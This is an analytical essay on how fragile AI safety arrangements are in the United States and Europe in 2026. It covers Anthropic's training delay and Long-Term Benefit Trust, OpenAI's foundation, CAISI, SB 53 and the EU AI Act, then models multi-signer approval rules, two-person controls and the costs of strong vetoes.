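Jassy spoke privately and Coxon publicly, but they also differed in rank. Jassy asked officials to look at one flaw in one product, which they could deal with by restricting that product. Coxon complained about a race between companies, and stopping it would take new rules for all of them. The June order needed a few officials in one administration to agree, while a law needed hundreds of legislators. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

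How many people had to agree, and whether they already wanted to act, probably mattered more than whether the warning was private. If Coxon had called Bessent to say that the whole industry was racing, Bessent could not have fixed this with a letter about one model and would probably have done little. If Jassy had posted Amazon's findings on X, the officials already pressing for export controls could have used them just as easily, which suggests that his warning did not need to be private to be effective.

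Drafts of Lutnick's letter would be the most useful evidence in the June case. If officials had written one before 11 June, Jassy supplied a reason for a decision they had nearly made. If they began drafting only after Bessent spoke to him, the call is much more likely to have caused the decision. The reports from the other companies would show whether they had found problems themselves or were repeating Amazon's, and any government request to Amazon would show who started the testing.

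In Coxon's case, the most useful evidence would be the dates on which congressional staff began drafting each bill, along with earlier drafts showing what changed after 8 September. Lawmakers could say when they first took an interest, though some will tend to give too early a date. It also matters when talks on the accord began, because Coxon cannot have started them if they were under way by August. If most of the employees who publicly backed him had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", he probably amplified people who had spoken before, but if most had not, his resignation prompted people to speak out who had not done so through the petition.

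## Which AI safety arrangements survive one person's change of mind

The United States had no federal law on advanced AI in December 2026, so the main safeguards were company promises, the companies' own governing bodies, and state and European laws. Some of these depend heavily on one person. How fragile a safeguard is depends on who can suspend it, how many people must agree, whether outsiders would notice, and who has enough leverage to override it.

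### A chief executive's promise

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

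Amodei can probably end both measures himself, since no outside body has to approve the start of training. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the judgement is Anthropic's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's stock market filing of 26 October to mean that it would not slow down unless its rivals did too. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down alone. That change was towards caution, but the company could change its position in the other direction just as easily.

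Outsiders learned of the delay on the last day of the month in which training was due to start. They would probably not notice if Anthropic ended the delay early or used a new model on the tenth day instead of the fifteenth, but employees would, especially those who had changed jobs because of the delay.

Anthropic's suppliers have some leverage. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is roughly $8 billion every six weeks, most of it presumably for computing power. A six-week delay in training a model would not waste $8 billion, because Anthropic could use the computers to serve customers instead. A year-long pause would be much harder to afford. Zinner adds that there is no evidence that a supplier has used its contract to pressure the company.

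Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are right, it matters little whether Amodei keeps this promise. A longer pause would matter more, but he would also be under more pressure to end it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status lets directors legally consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Anthropic therefore created a trust with five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of that vote.

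No trustee can act alone. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, and with four of the five seats filled in the autumn of 2026, a majority was three. But they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They influence the company mainly by choosing directors, and the directors they choose outnumber the others by only one. If the board ever split according to who elected each director, any one of the trust's four directors could decide the vote by switching sides. The trustees could remove that director, though perhaps not before the decision took effect.

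The trust lost its board majority when one director resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, one of four directors chosen by the trust, stepped down in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, able to break a tie. Nothing suggests that the board split this way, and directors do not simply obey whoever appointed them. Still, for several months a safeguard meant to check Amodei would have depended on his own vote in a tie, even though nobody had decided to suspend it.

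The trust can also lose all its power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the trust's original terms. One let a large enough majority of stockholders amend them without the trustees' consent. This was a "failsafe" in case the trustees misused their position, and the required majority would grow over time. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them.

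Employees may be a weaker check than they seem. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, when a profitable share sale was at risk, and Anthropic's staff could all face similar pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose their special voting stock if they join a rival. Someone who left Anthropic for a competitor in protest would therefore have no vote on whether to keep the trust.

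The founders' power does not depend on any one of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of them can't agree, their share votes as the public's shares do. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. But the founders are close colleagues, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela, the company's president, sits on the board's nominating committee, which gets advance notice of new trustees. That notice would give the company time to argue against a candidate, but not the power to veto one.

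Outsiders now know more about these rules. Days before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, called the trust opaque because its terms were still secret. Anthropic then filed the trust agreement with its other documents. As a listed company, it must also report a director's departure within four business days, so the public would now learn quickly of a vacancy like the one Kreps left.

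### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety matters, the directors of the business must consider OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

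The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could not sit on the board of the business, but every other foundation director did at the time of the reorganisation. A dispute that threatened the company would have put nearly all the foundation's directors under the same pressure at once. Committee members can presumably lift a halt by majority vote, and the foundation's board could change the committee's membership. Even a committee that holds firm can stop only the releases it knows about, and it relies on the company for most of its information.

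The attorneys general make this arrangement sturdier than the one that failed in 2023. OpenAI agreed to warn Delaware's attorney general before significant changes in its governance, so at least one outside office should hear of them beforehand. Each state made its own agreement, and a concession from one would not release OpenAI from its promises to the other. But both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may care less. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify an agreement that got in the way of a stock market listing.

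The foundation has formal authority, but the staff and the suppliers of computing power still have the leverage. If a committee halted an important release, employees could threaten to leave en masse, as they did in 2023. The committee would have one advantage over the 2023 directors if it published its reasons on the first day, because it would be asking employees to accept a delay rather than the loss of their chief executive.

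### The government's testing centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, mostly under voluntary agreements with companies. It is part of the Commerce Department, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and redirected it in June 2025 without a vote in Congress, and a secretary could cut it back in much the same way.

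In 2026 the centre's head left after three months. The centre survived, and its technical staff could continue tests already under way. A new head still has to win the trust of the companies that voluntarily share unreleased models and the officials who decide whether to act on the results. Reporters will notice when a director leaves but are less likely to notice that a test was shorter than planned or that nobody read its findings.

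Lutnick's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that the Commerce Department's leaders can compel a company to act when they want to. But whether CAISI's findings lead to action depends heavily on one official's judgement.

### Laws and the people who enforce them

Laws are usually harder to suspend than promises, though one person can matter a great deal before a bill becomes law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict California AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which he could not repeal on his own.

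SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A company may change its plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false statements about whether it is following the plan. Anthropic could strengthen its 14-day waiting rule by putting it in its published plan. Amodei could still drop the rule, but the company would have to explain why.

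The law also bars companies from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks if they warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger. It might not have protected Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining. It also doesn't clearly cover warnings to a private evaluator such as METR, which matters for cases like Tomek Korbak's. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, of up to $1 million per violation, so an attorney general who lost interest could leave much of the law unenforced. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, so that part depends less on one official.

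No single politician can repeal the European Union's AI Act. Changing it requires approval from the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, normally 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the population. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Pressure on many politicians at once can still weaken the act. In November 2025, after complaints from industry, the Commission proposed delaying some of the rules for high-risk uses of AI.

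US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would protect employees who report AI-related dangers or violations to the government or inside their company, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. It would have weakened OpenAI's old exit agreements, but would not clearly have covered Daniel Kokotajlo's conversations with a journalist.

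| Arrangement | Who can suspend it | Who would know | What could override or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Probably Amodei alone | Employees | Bills for computing power, competition |
| Anthropic's trust | The founders with the employees | The public, if the company reports it as required | One director changing sides in a close vote |
| OpenAI's safety committee | A majority of the committee, or the foundation's board | The committee, and the attorneys general if governance changes | Staff and suppliers of computing power |
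| CAISI's testing | The Commerce Secretary | Its staff and the companies | Companies that stop cooperating |
| SB 53 | California's lawmakers, or Congress | Everyone | An attorney general who does not enforce it |
| EU AI Act | Parliament and a qualified majority of governments | Everyone | Weak enforcement, lobbying |

### Three signatures

Requiring several signatures is an obvious way to reduce dependence on one person. Suppose three people must judge whether a model is safe to release. Each has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one, and their errors are independent. If all three must agree, they approve 0.1% of dangerous models (0.1³) but block 27.1% of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). If two approvals are enough, both error rates are 2.8%.

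Pressure that affects all the signers at once changes these numbers a lot. Suppose that 5% of the time a deadline or a threat to the company makes all of them approve whatever is in front of them. The chance that all three signers approve a dangerous model is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the 0.1% chance without that pressure.

The last column of the table shows what happens if one signer has changed sides and will approve anything, while the other signers face no common pressure.

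| Rule | Blocks a safe model | Approves a dangerous one | The same, with common pressure 5% of the time | The same, if one signer approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 10% | 14.5% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% | 19% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1% |
| All ten | 65% | Almost 0% | 5.0% | Almost 0% |

Requiring unanimity protects well against a signer who has become too permissive, but if one signer starts rejecting everything, the panel can approve nothing. A panel that needs only two of three approvals still approves 81% of safe models in that case, and it also limits the damage from a signer who is too permissive.

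Which rule is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Requiring all three to approve instead of two prevents 2.7 wrongful approvals per 100 dangerous models and adds 24.3 wrongful rejections per 100 safe ones. If half the models are dangerous, unanimity is worthwhile when a wrongful approval is at least nine times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If only one in ten is dangerous, a wrongful approval must be at least 81 times as bad. It seems worse than that for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that sometimes gives poor legal advice.

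### Making the signers independent

Going from three signers to ten barely reduces the risk from pressure that affects all of them. If that pressure occurs 1% of the time instead of 5%, the rate of wrongful approvals with three signers falls from 5.1% to 1.1%. Making a few signers more independent is therefore usually better than adding more.

Paying auditors from a source other than the company they audit is the remedy with the best evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. In an experiment, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted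 less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from pay alone. The results also may not carry over to language models, because auditing them is less routine than measuring pollution.

Under the White House accord, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If they choose and pay those auditors themselves, the arrangement will be closer to the old system in Gujarat. Amodei has proposed a stricter system. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. A company could not easily choose a lenient auditor under such a system, particularly if the government assigned the auditors. It could still hinder them by limiting what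 employees tell them, so those employees need protection as well.

Signers also need separate sources of information. Three people who read the same summary, as OpenAI's outside directors did in 2023, can all be wrong for the same reason. One of them should be able to question the engineers directly, and another could commission a separate test. This takes time, and outsiders who investigate for themselves will sometimes misunderstand what they find.

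People can make a later reversal easier to judge by recording their reasons in advance. Anthropic could publish the results it needs to see before it resumes pretraining. If it resumed without them, Amodei would have to explain what had changed. Robert Lund's reversal before the Challenger launch might have been harder if Thiokol had written down months earlier what evidence it needed to recommend a launch in the cold. But people who don't yet know much will write poor conditions, and they may then follow a bad rule too long or learn to ignore their own rules.

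A notice period makes a sudden reversal less dangerous by giving others time to respond. If a company had to tell its safety committee 14 days before weakening a safeguard, a chief executive could not drop the safeguard over a weekend. But notice helps whoever can make better use of the time, which is why Ilya Sutskever kept his case against Sam Altman secret. Notice is therefore better suited to decisions to remove a safeguard than to investigations of the person in charge.

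Protected reporting helps when all the signers have given in and someone below them knows it. It works only if the employee can reach someone who can act, and it does little for an employee whose career in a small industry ends anyway. A fund that replaced a year or two of lost salary might encourage more disclosures than a right to sue, though it would also attract some weak complaints.

### Two people, two keys

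The American military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. In a missile launch centre, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both, so an officer who breaks down or changes allegiance can't launch the missiles alone.

The two-person rule works well partly because each officer checks something definite, such as whether the codes in an order match. There is no equivalent check for whether an AI model is safe. A second signer would have to interpret the same ambiguous test results as the first, probably under the same deadline, much as the officers on the submarine B-59 shared the same strain. The rule would fit specific actions better, such as copying a model's weights, turning off the system that monitors it or giving it internet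 access during a test. For those, a second person can check whether someone with the authority to approve the action has done so.

The two-person rule does not cover the American president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The two launch officers check only that the order is genuine. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. An AI company would have the same gap if it required two engineers to approve every sensitive action but let its chief executive cancel the requirement.

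### When the one person is right

Rules that one person can't break also stop people who are careful and right, though most people who want to limit individual discretion have a reckless person in mind. If Anthropic's charter had required its shareholders to approve any delay in training, Amodei might have been unable to slow down in November. A strict confidentiality rule could have kept OpenAI's exit agreements secret for longer.

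Poland's parliament shows how badly a strong veto can go wrong. From the middle of the seventeenth century, any single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. The veto was meant to protect liberty, but foreign powers found they could block a reform by bribing one deputy. By the time Poland abolished the veto in 1791, its neighbours had already taken part of its territory, and they divided up the rest within four years. The veto was not the only cause, but it made the country's other problems much harder to fix. If an AI company gave each of ten safety officers a permanent veto, a rival or an angry investor would likewise have ten people to try to bribe or pressure.

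One compromise is to make stopping easier than restarting. Any safety officer could pause a release for 14 days, and two of three reviewers would then have to agree to extend the pause. This would give a lone objector two weeks to convince others, while limiting the delay from a mistaken objection. The delays would add up if many people had this power. Stopping can also carry risks. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June 2026, organisations using it to find flaws in their own software also lost access.

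Rules that are hard to change can also preserve mistakes. Anthropic described its trust as a modest experiment, which is a reason not to make it permanent before seeing the results. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. If he is right, making its present form too hard to change would keep the wrong people in charge of the safeguard.

A safety rule that can be amended slowly is probably better than one that can't be amended at all. A company could require two votes, six months apart, before it weakened a safety rule, and publish its reasons after the first. One frightened or impatient person could not then undo the rule in a weekend, but people who still thought it was wrong six months later could change it. But six months is a long time in this industry. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 and adopted another for its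 stock market listing in November. A six-month wait would have delayed any change to the trust's powers in those documents, whether it strengthened or weakened the trust, unless the rule distinguished between the two, in which case someone would have had to decide which kind each change was.
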